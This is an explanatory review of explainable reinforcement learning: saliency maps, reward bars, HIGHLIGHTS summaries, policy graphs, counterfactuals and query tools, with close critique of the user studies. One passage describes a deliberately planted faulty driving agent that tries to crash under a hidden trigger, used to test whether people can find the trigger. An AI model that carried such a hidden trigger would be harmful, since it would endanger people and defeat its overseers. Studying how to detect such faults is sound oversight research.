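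People easily see intentions in behaviour, but this does not show that they are right. In a 1944 experiment that Miller describes, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat such impressions as hypotheses to check against many runs. They guessed that each agent in Overcooked, a game about cooking and serving soup, would want to fill the pot and deliver the soup. But in one kitchen, an agent often put onions in the pot and never delivered any soup.

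### When the input contains the history

Some agents receive a record of their earlier steps as part of the input, as language-model agents usually do. A saliency map can then highlight those steps. Beechey and colleagues did this for a small version of Mastermind, in which the agent has three attempts to guess a code of two letters, each A or B. The board shows all earlier guesses and their clues.

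The agent first guessed AA and learned that one letter was in the right place. It then guessed BA, and the clue from the first guess scored highly for that choice. BA was wrong. When the agent then chose AB, the correct code, BA and its clues scored highly. In this example, the highlighted steps are the evidence for the next move, and a person explaining the same guesses would probably point to the same clues.

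This answers the objection about memory, at least for memories that the record contains. But it does not show the purpose of a guess, which readers know only from the rules of Mastermind. For the opening guess, the map highlighted the empty row where the guess would go, although the purpose of an opening guess is to get a clue. After the first clue, the code could have been AB or BA. The clue's high score on the map explains why the agent did not guess AA again, but not why it tried BA before AB.

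## What non-experts learn from saliency maps, reward bars and summaries

Researchers test what people without AI training learn from an explanation of an agent by showing them the explanation and then asking them to describe how the agent works, predict its next move, name its goal or pick the better of two agents. Many studies also ask how satisfied or confident people feel. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates predicting an agent's next action from identifying its goal. Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so people may struggle to infer the larger plan from explanations of single actions.

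### Studies with image classifiers

Most user studies of saliency maps concern image classifiers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of them, 47 of which compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. Maps improved participants' performance in 26 of these 47 studies, had no effect in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several results, such as for different kinds of image.

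In tasks about the classifier, such as predicting which label it would choose, maps usually helped only when the classifier was wrong. In tasks about the image, such as naming a species of bird, they usually helped only when the classifier was right. The choice of attribution method made little difference. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests, so some of the benefits may be due to chance.

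Müller left out studies that used videos, so the review contains little about agents apart from the chess experiment by Puri and colleagues.

### Recognising an agent that relies on hints

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels at the top of the screen. The students watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who correctly chose the agent without useful hints as having the more robust strategy rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students also identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

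No group watched the plain videos twice, so some students might have changed their minds without the maps. But those who switched generally gave "the green dots", meaning the hint pixels, as their reason. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students chose the wrong agent or could not tell.

### Reward bars

Reward decomposition splits an agent's Q-values by type of reward. The developer first sorts the rewards into types, such as points for damaging enemies and penalties for damaging friends. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

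Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For each action, the user sees one bar for each type of reward. Comparing the bars of two actions shows what the agent expects to gain and lose by choosing one over the other. Researchers had used the technique to speed up learning before Erwig and colleagues proposed it as a form of explanation in 2018.

After each move, training adjusts every part by the same rule:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [ r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′) ]

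Here r_c is the immediate reward of type c, α sets how fast the agent learns, and a′ is the action the agent will take next. All the parts must use the same a′. Suppose one action in the next situation is worth 5 points of one type and another action is worth 4 points of a different type. If each part used the action with the highest value for its own reward type, the total would be 9, although the agent can get at most 5.

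The two maze agents in the previous section had identical saliency maps, but reward bars can distinguish them. The bars for "left" would show 4.8 under "door" for the door agent and 4.8 under "keys" for the key agent. They would not show the route or how long the agent expects to take. They also depend on someone choosing informative reward types, since a single bar labelled "points" would be no better than the ordinary Q-value.

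### The tank experiment

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared reward bars with saliency maps. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Each person saw no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars or both, with about 31 people in each group.

The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one each turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or a friendly object is damaged. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. The six types of reward covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. To make the saliency maps, software altered one property of an object,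 such as its health or whether it was a friend, and recorded how much a Q-value changed.

In a two-hour session, each person worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. After the last decision, they described the agent's method in their own words.

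The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and deducted some for mistakes. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

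| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Maps and bars together, against no explanation | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars, against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps, against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

People who saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars scored higher than those who saw no explanation, by roughly 23 points according to the variances in the paper. Neither display alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. The evidence is fairly good for the bars but weak for the maps.

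The group with both displays could also view four rows of maps, compared with one row for the group with maps only, so the extra maps may have contributed to the higher scores. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this uncontrolled difference in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer analysis of the same experiment.

The instructions may also have affected the result. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which is close to one of the four ideas they were marking answers for. They introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to think a map shows where the AI is looking.

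### What each display helped people notice

Four observations came up more often among people who had seen a particular display.

| Observation about the agent | People who made it | How many of them had seen the display |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| It considers future points, not only present ones | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It expects penalties that will not come | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
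| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

About half of the participants saw bars and the rest saw maps, so if the displays made no difference, we would expect about half of the people in each row to have seen the display named there. The 9 out of 13 and the 10 out of 15 could easily be chance, but the 36 out of 46 is unlikely to be.

The third observation concerns a fault in the agent. During training, some of the agent's random moves hit friendly objects, so its Q-values included the expected loss of reward from such accidents. The random moves stopped after training, but the Q-values did not change, so the bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia". An ordinary Q-value would have hidden it in the total. Still, only 8 of the 62 people who saw bars mentioned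 it.

The maps may have helped people see that the agent changed its behaviour when its health was low, because one map showed how much health mattered. One participant who had seen only maps wrote that an agent unable to destroy anything would throw itself at the target where it could do the most damage.

### Predicting the next move

The predictions were a harder test because people made each one before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and no display was best throughout.

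At decisions 6, 9 and 11, people with both displays were the least accurate and people with no explanation were the most accurate. At decision 6, one participant without an explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had both displays, guessed wrong after trying to combine the agent's own health, the distinction between friend and enemy, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies. At four other decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without an explanation were right, which left little room for any display to improve accuracy.

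Bars did seem to help at the three decisions that involved enemy tanks. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but many people expected it to defend its friends against them. The two groups that saw bars predicted these decisions more accurately than the two that didn't. None of the six reward types was for destroying a tank, which may have made it easier to see that the agent ignored them. Still, more than three-quarters of all participants were wrong about one of the three decisions.

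People who saw reward bars often predicted the agent's move by first trying to guess what the next bars would look like. They did this in about 3.4 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 1.0 for people who tried to guess the next saliency maps. People who saw bars also referred less often to the game itself. Anderson and colleagues could not establish whether guessing the bars improved their predictions.

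The displays took effort to use. People who saw bars, with or without maps, reported more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). At every decision, seeing both displays added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Choosing which moments to show

Someone who wants to know how an agent plays could simply watch it, but most moments in a long game are uninformative. A self-driving car on an empty motorway shows little about how it will react when another car cuts in. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects a few short scenes from many hours of play. It scores the importance of each situation by the gap between the best and the worst action:

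I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the Q-values for left, right and up are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 in an empty corridor of Pac-Man. The choice hardly matters, and the importance is 0.2. With a ghost just to the right, the values might be 5, −3 and 4, which gives an importance of 8. The software keeps the situations with the highest importance and shows each with the moments before and after it.

The most important situations may all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. Less important situations of a different kind can then stay in the summary.

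In two experiments with 40 and 48 people, Amir and Amir asked participants to pick the better of two Pac-Man agents. People did better with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with randomly chosen scenes, and better still with the more varied summaries.

The importance scores come from the agent's own Q-values, so a summary can leave out scenes where the agent misjudges the danger. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are harmful, its Q-values will be similar whether or not a ghost is near, and the method will give a fatal encounter a low importance score.

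### Summaries with and without saliency maps

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps add anything to such summaries. The 134 participants, recruited online, watched videos of three Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received a large extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each video had five scenes, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half the participants also saw saliency maps as green highlighting over the video.

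These agents could choose among nine joystick actions, and some had hardly ever tried certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be arbitrary. The researchers therefore changed the importance formula to use the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions instead. This has a drawback, because "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. If both lead away from a ghost, the gap is close to zero even though the situation is dangerous.

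For each agent, participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in words. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. Huber and colleagues treat this choice as a measure of appropriate trust, and count it as correct when the chosen agent has the higher actual game score.

| | Random scenes | Random scenes with maps | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS with maps |
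|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for selecting important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Choices of the better agent (chance is 50%) | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction in the strategy task, from 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

The choice of scenes mattered more than the maps. Among people who saw no maps, those shown HIGHLIGHTS scenes were better at selecting important objects (p = 0.008) and at choosing the better agent (p = 0.014) than those shown random scenes. Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS scenes made almost no difference to either result.

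The maps may have helped in two ways. With random scenes, they raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54 to 65 per cent (p = 0.062). With scenes from HIGHLIGHTS, they raised the average score for describing the strategies from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues compare the second result with the p-value of 0.086 that Anderson and colleagues found for maps in the tank experiment. But their own p-values appear to be one-sided, meaning they come from tests for differences in the predicted direction only. A two-sided test would give about 0.18 for the descriptions, which is weaker evidence than in the tank experiment.

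The saliency maps may have misled people when the scenes themselves were uninformative, an effect that a one-sided test could not detect. With random scenes, people who saw maps scored 0.73 for selecting important objects, compared with 1.5 for those who did not. The reported p-value is 0.965 because the test was one-sided and the difference went in the opposite direction to the prediction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

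In their written answers, people who saw the saliency maps were more likely to notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS scenes were more likely to identify what the agent was pursuing, such as power pills or blue ghosts. This fits the argument that a saliency map shows what an agent responds to, but that the agent's goal is easier to see from its behaviour.

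Most people who saw maps did not mention them when they justified their answers. Some found the green areas hard to follow in a moving picture. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its highlighting covered many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned which information mattered. The maps also came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gave similar results whichever action it was explaining, so a different type of map might have been more useful.

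### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four such questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

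| Explanation | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With 400 answers per explanation, the result for saliency maps was no different from guessing. But the answers were not spread evenly, and the most popular one was wrong for each of the four goals. For example, people most often mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for each goal differed from those that were important to the network.

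The forecast of rewards resembles reward bars, except that it splits the expected return by time instead of by type of reward. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life in 50.5 per cent of cases, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals they did little better than chance. Reward bars with suitable labels would show whether the agent expects small positive rewards from dots or from ghosts, but the forecast does not.

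The comparison favours the video because it shows what the agent does next, while a saliency map covers only a single moment. Even with the video, almost half of the answers were wrong. Towers had also helped develop both of the methods that came out best. A fairer test would overlay the saliency maps on a video. Huber and colleagues did this and found that the maps added little to well-chosen scenes.

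### Confidence and satisfaction

People's confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the experiment by Towers and colleagues, people felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only 24 per cent of those 188 were correct. When people answered from a sentence naming the next action, their very confident answers were correct 21 per cent of the time, less often than their other answers. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only when people answered from the video.

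Asking people how well they had understood the explanation also showed almost no difference between the video and the sentence. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.56 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence, although people were right nearly twice as often with the video.

Reported trust can mislead in the same way. Müller notes that saliency maps for image classifiers often increased people's reported trust without making them any better at working with the classifier. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to choose an agent and checking the choice against the game scores. But that task measures only whether people can pick the better of two agents, not whether they would know when to take over from that agent.

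### Small games and student samples

The participants in the tank experiment were not experts in AI, but they were not typical of the public either. Half were engineering students, and 78 per cent had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Among participants who saw no explanation, experienced players tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). This advantage disappeared among participants who saw reward bars. Bars may therefore be most useful to people unfamiliar with strategy games, but only 27 participants had played for less than ten hours, and only about five of them were in the group with no explanation.

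The online studies reached a wider range of people, but these participants had little reason to study an explanation closely. Half of the participants in Towers and colleagues' experiment finished the survey, including its 16 questions about goals, in about 14 minutes. Someone who supervises an agent at work could spend weeks learning to read its explanations, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that much practice. Evidence on professionals is also scarce for image classifiers, where Müller found that only about 9 per cent of studies used experts in the subject of the images.

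The games were simple and mostly familiar. A person watching Pac-Man already knows that ghosts are dangerous and can guess why an agent turns away from one. A viewer might learn little from a video of an unfamiliar task. Larger tasks would also make the displays harder to read. In the tank game, four possible targets and six types of reward produced 24 bars, each with five saliency maps. StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, allows roughly 10²⁶ actions at each step, so someone would have to choose a few to show.

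## Explaining agents by goals, counterfactuals and answers to questions

Saliency maps and reward bars leave people to work out what an agent is trying to achieve. Other methods name a goal, show what would have changed the agent's choice, or answer a user's question. Researchers have tested only some of these methods with people, and always on small simulated tasks.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour from logs of its runs. Someone first chooses a set of named conditions, such as "holding a key", and software sorts every observation by the conditions it meets. Each combination of conditions becomes a node. The software then counts which action the agent takes at each node and which node comes next:

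P(s′, a | s) = times the agent took action a at s and arrived at s′ / times it was at s

This requires no access to the agent's network or its rewards. The log below is invented and covers 200 runs in a maze like the earlier one, with its key, door and small reward.

| Node | Visits | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| At the junction, no key | 200 | Took the key: 120. Took the small reward, which ended the run: 80 |
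| Key in hand | 150 | Reached the door: 90. Wandered about with the key: 30. Ran out of time: 30 |
| At the door with the key | 90 | Opened the door: 72. Waited until time ran out: 18 |

A user can see that the agent takes the key 60 per cent of the time and opens the door on 80 per cent of its visits there. Hayes and Shah built graphs of this kind for robots in 2017 to answer questions such as "When do you do this?" But the counts at the junction do not show the agent's goal in taking the key.

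### Adding intentions to the graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user propose a desire, which consists of one or more nodes and an action to take there, such as opening the door at the third node. Working backwards from the door gives the strength of the intention at each node, which is the probability of fulfilling the desire from there:

- at the door: 72/90 = 0.8
- key in hand: I = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × I, so I = 0.6
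- at the junction: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The 0.2 × I term is there because the agent sometimes wanders and ends up at the same node. The last figure matches the log, in which 72 of the 200 runs ended with an open door.

The user also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph supports these answers:

- What do you intend to do, now that you have the key? Open the door (0.6).
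- How? Go to the door, then open it. The software finds this route by moving to the node with the strongest intention at each step.
- Why did you go to the door? It raised the probability of opening it from 0.6 to 0.8.

Taking the key also raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.6, but the method classes it as unintentional because 0.36 is below the threshold. With a lower threshold, the method would explain more of the agent's behaviour but also attribute more intentions that the agent does not fulfil.

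| Threshold | Share of visits with an intention | Average probability of fulfilling it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.80 |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs for agents in Overcooked, each from 1,500 runs. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77 per cent of the time, with an average probability of 0.91. In another kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving soup had an intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they spent most of the game apparently idle.

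Stretches without an intention can point to a problem. In one run, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps while both pots were full of soup and its partner was not passing it a plate. Later the agent stood by the serving area with soup in its hands, but kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while it was holding soup.

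They did not test the graphs with users either, so there is no direct evidence that the graphs help people understand an agent. Someone also has to choose the conditions, and a poor choice can make a graph misleading. If "key in hand" covers both the door key and a useless one, the graph assigns the agent the same intention to open the door whichever key it holds, even if the agent only takes the right key to the door.

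In an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the two cooks, the researchers made a copy of one agent that chose its actions from the graph's probabilities. With the simplest set of conditions, the pair's score fell by 107.99, its entire usual score, so the copy evidently earned nothing. When they added the partner's position to the conditions, the copy did as well as the original. The figures for intentions hardly differed between the two graphs, so a graph can have good figures for intentions without capturing how the agent chooses.

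### What the world would have had to be like

A policy graph is little help in explaining why an agent did not do something else, because the log may contain few or no examples of the other action. Counterfactual explanations address this question. Some show how the situation would have to change for the agent to act differently, and others show what would follow from a different action.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate a picture of the situation in which the agent would have acted as the user expected. Their agent already has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see after a given action. They add a reverse world model, which predicts what came before, and train it on the same recordings played backwards.

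Suppose a user expected a robot to fetch milk, but it walked past the cow. The forward model predicts the scene after the robot has fetched the milk. From that scene and the action, the reverse model generates the scene that should have come before. If the cow is in a different place in the generated scene, the user can guess that the robot failed because the cow had moved.

Singh and colleagues tested this online with 70 people. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, after the researchers had changed something in its surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each run, and 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Everyone then tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

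| Change | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Needed object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others.

These differences are large, but they may be weak evidence of how well people understood the agent. The researchers had trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. A picture of what the agent "expected" was therefore close to a picture of the original layout, and people could answer by spotting the difference. Showing a third group a snapshot of the original layout would have shown how much the reverse model contributed. Singh and colleagues also suggest that users could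 rearrange the surroundings, guided by the pictures, to get the behaviour they want, but they did not test this.

A generated picture can mislead if the agent would not take the expected action in that situation. Singh and colleagues report no test of this, and they warn that the model may predict poorly in situations unlike those in training.

### Searching for the smallest change

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this problem by running the agent on every situation in its search. The search starts from the actual situation and tests situations one step away, then two steps away, and so on, until the agent chooses a different action. Each step changes one variable, for example by moving a taxi one square or giving its passenger a different destination. The search returns the smallest changes that alter the action, along with the connected region of situations in which the action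 stays the same.

In a simple taxi game, a trained agent stood beside its passenger and chose "pick up". The region contained only three situations, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. In another situation, where the agent chose to drive south, the region contained 125 situations. An agent halfway through training had wrongly chosen north there, and any single step changed its action.

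These answers are exact for the agent's policy, but they depend on which variables the user lists and what distances the user assigns between values. The search may also return a situation that could never arise in the game. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test whether people find the results useful.

Gajcin and Dusparic warn that a counterfactual with unrealistic changes can waste people's effort and erode their trust. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured how often such changes occur. They compared four methods on 100 decisions by an agent that moves bicycles between stations in a simulated hire scheme. One method trains a network to generate altered situations. Training took more than half a day, after which the network generated each situation in less than a millisecond, but 18 per cent of the situations broke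 basic rules, for example by putting more bicycles at a station than it has room for.

The other three methods search through situations that the agent could actually reach. None of their results broke the rules, but each took between 35 seconds and three minutes. One of these methods searches for later events that would lead to a different decision, and another searches for an earlier event that would have had to go differently. Gajcin and colleagues compared the methods on speed, realism and variety, but not on what people learned from them.

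### Comparing the outcomes of two actions

To explain why an agent did not turn right, software can run a simulation twice from the same moment, once with the action the agent took and once with a right turn, and show the results side by side. Amitai, Septon and Amir published a method of this kind in 2024. In the maze with two kinds of agent, one of each agent's two runs would end at the small reward. The other would end at the open door for the door agent and at the second key for the key agent, so the comparison distinguishes the two agents.

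Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, extend the idea from a single action to a whole stretch of behaviour. Their agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at set levels. A user can ask what would happen if one pump ran at 2.5 volts for a while, if the agent were more cautious, or if a simple on-off switch replaced it. For "more cautious", the software smooths the agent's actions:

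new action = previous new action + α · (agent's action − previous new action)

If a pump is at 2 volts and the agent would raise it to 6 and keep it there, setting α = 0.3 gives voltages of 3.2, then 4.04, then 4.63. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the agent's movements.

One comparison shows a user why actions that looked like a mistake were the better choice. The water level in one tank at first moved away from its target. When the software reversed the agent's actions, this movement disappeared, but the same problem grew worse in the other lower tank and overall control suffered, because each pump affects both tanks.

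Such a comparison shows what would have happened, which may differ from what the agent based its choice on. The tank agent in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, for example, predicted penalties that would never occur, and a simulation would show only that none occurred. The forced action may also put the agent in a situation it never met in training. If the agent then plays badly, the alternative action looks worse than it is.

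### Questions in plain language

TalkToAgent is designed mainly so that users don't have to know which kind of explanation they need. A language model reads the question and picks a tool: Shapley values for the current inputs, expected rewards split by type and time, or one of the comparisons above. If the tool needs new code, such as a program for an on-off switch, the model writes it, and other copies of the model check and correct it. Another copy describes the resulting charts in words.

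Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions and checked whether language models picked the right tool for each. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, picked correctly 97.5 per cent of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6 per cent of the time without them. The smallest model tested picked correctly 85.0 per cent of the time without examples. Most errors were on vague requests, such as to "keep the same action", for which more than one tool was suitable.

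This accuracy measures the choice of tool. The researchers judged the written explanations from a few examples and did not test the system with anyone who runs such equipment. A clear paragraph about a chart can also hide the limits of the method behind it. When the system uses Shapley values to answer "Why did the agent do this?", the answer has all the problems of input attribution, but the user may never learn which method produced it.

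### Asking to see a behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) answers questions with video. The user describes a behaviour by choosing from menus, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded runs. In a motorway simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 queries.

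The system turns each query into a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The example becomes

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point from now on" and G means "at every point from now on". The software reads forwards through the recording until a matching clip has ended, then backwards to find where it began. The search itself took about 0.2 seconds on average.

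In a first study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries to videos and to written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of participants were right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Nearly all the errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misreading the condition on the middle of the clip. The study shows that people can learn to use the menus, but it does not show that they learn anything about the agent.

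The second study tested that with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. The researchers built a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT to look for the trigger. The other five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, which shows the moments when the choice of action matters most.

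| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average final score, from 0 to 3 | 1.88 | 1.40 |

All the students made their first guesses after watching the same two videos, before they used either system for this agent. The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead, but three of its members replaced the correct guess with a vaguer one because they could not find clips to test it. Students with ASQ-IT could ask for clips of the car in lane 2 with no other car below it and see whether it still lost control. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the first author sat with each student and encouraged them to think aloud. But because the fault was planted, the study had a known right answer, which few studies of agents have.

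A query can mislead because it returns only matching clips. Someone who asks for moves from lane 1 to lane 4 will see the agent succeed every time, no matter how often it failed. One student had expected to see failures, and the experimenter had to correct this. Another grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Users therefore need to search for clips that would contradict their guess, but the system does not prompt them to.

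### Explaining a team

When several agents work together, users also want to know who does what and in which order. If each robot acts on its own observations and there is no shared clock, the logs may not show which of two robots finished first. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include this uncertainty in their explanations. Their software draws each task as a node, with an arrow to that robot's next task. It treats the order of two tasks as known only if arrows lead from one to the other.

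Suppose robot 1 does task A and then helps robot 2 with task C, while robot 3 does task B alone. An arrow leads from A to C, and nothing connects B to either. If a user asks when robots 1 and 2 do C, the answer is that A must be complete and B may need to be. If the user asks what happens after C, the answer includes B as a task that may follow. If the user asks why the robots don't do C, the software compares the conditions in the question with runs in which they completed C and lists what was missing.

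"Must" here means only that A came before C in the recorded runs. If robot 1 always happens to do A first, C might be possible without it. "May" can be too weak to be useful. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answer were "may" conditions.

Boggess and colleagues ran two studies in which people from universities each used both the new method and a simpler one based on a separate policy graph for each robot. In the first, 20 people answered questions about summaries of a team's plans. They got an average of 4.25 of 6 right with the new diagrams, which the researchers had converted into tables and rules, and 3.1 with the separate graphs. In the second, 21 people predicted what the robots would do from answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. They did much better with the new method's answers for all three types of question.

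The second comparison favoured the new method, because the simpler one left out every uncertain condition and could miss tasks that the robots shared. It shows that separate graphs explain a team badly, but gives little evidence of how well a policy graph explains one agent. The ratings are also hard to interpret. In the first study, people learned how many questions they had got right before they rated each method, and even so they rated the new one higher on only one of seven scales. In the second study, people rated it higher on all seven, but if they too had been told their scores, this may have influenced their ratings.

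The diagrams are compact because each covers a single run. With nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for the separate graphs, which covered 100 runs. But those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so no single diagram could represent how the team usually works.

### Goals the agent may not have

Explaining an agent by its goals can credit it with an intention it does not have. In a policy graph, this can happen because the surroundings make an outcome likely whatever the agent does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this by replacing one cook with a program that acted randomly. Its graph contained some nodes with strong intentions, because random moves from those nodes usually led to the action counted as desired. In one kitchen, the program was at such nodes less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so it was still clearly distinguishable from the trained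 agents in the overall figures.

A user who asks about one of those nodes would still get the answer that the random program intended to act as it did. Comparing the agent with the random program at each node would be safer. If the maze agent opens the door with probability 0.6 once it has the key, and a random program does so with probability 0.55, the user learns something about the maze from the graph but very little about the agent.

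The average probability of fulfilment does not solve the problem either, because the software computes it from the same graph. If the conditions leave out something the agent reacts to, the error affects both the supposed intention and the estimate of its reliability. Counting how often the agent fulfils its supposed intentions in new runs would be an independent check.

The other methods can suggest goals and beliefs in less obvious ways. In Singh and colleagues' study, the pictures that supposedly showed what the agent expected came from a separate network that the agent does not use when it acts. In one of TalkToAgent's examples, the explanation was that the agent first prioritised the water level in one tank and later dealt with both. This was based on a simulated run in which the error in that tank shrank first. But the reward function weights both tanks equally, and the pipe connections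 between them could produce the same order.

A user can also mistake a by-product of one goal for a goal in itself. Suppose the second key in the maze lay behind the door. The key agent would open the door in almost every run, and a user who had proposed "open the door" as a desire would find strong support for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that statistics from an agent's past runs are not enough to answer questions about what it would do in different circumstances. To find out whether this agent aims to open the door for its own sake, someone has to move the second key in front of the door and run the agent again.

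## Explaining language-model agents from their traces

A Pac-Man agent outputs only joystick moves, so researchers have to construct any explanation of its behaviour. An agent built on a language model also writes text. When asked to move a flight to Tuesday, for example, it writes some reasoning, calls a tool that searches for flights, reads the result, and continues until it has changed the booking or given up. The trace of this run can already look like an explanation, because it contains sentences such as "This is a basic ticket, so I need to check the rules first."

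The trace is also the agent's input, because at each step the language model receives its instructions and everything that has happened so far, or a summary of it. Researchers can label what went wrong in a trace, score how much each part contributed to a later action, or edit the trace and rerun the agent. They can also read the reasons the agent wrote down.

### Labelling what went wrong

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of a classifier with explanations of agents. It concluded that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose why an agent's run failed, but that labels based on the trace can.

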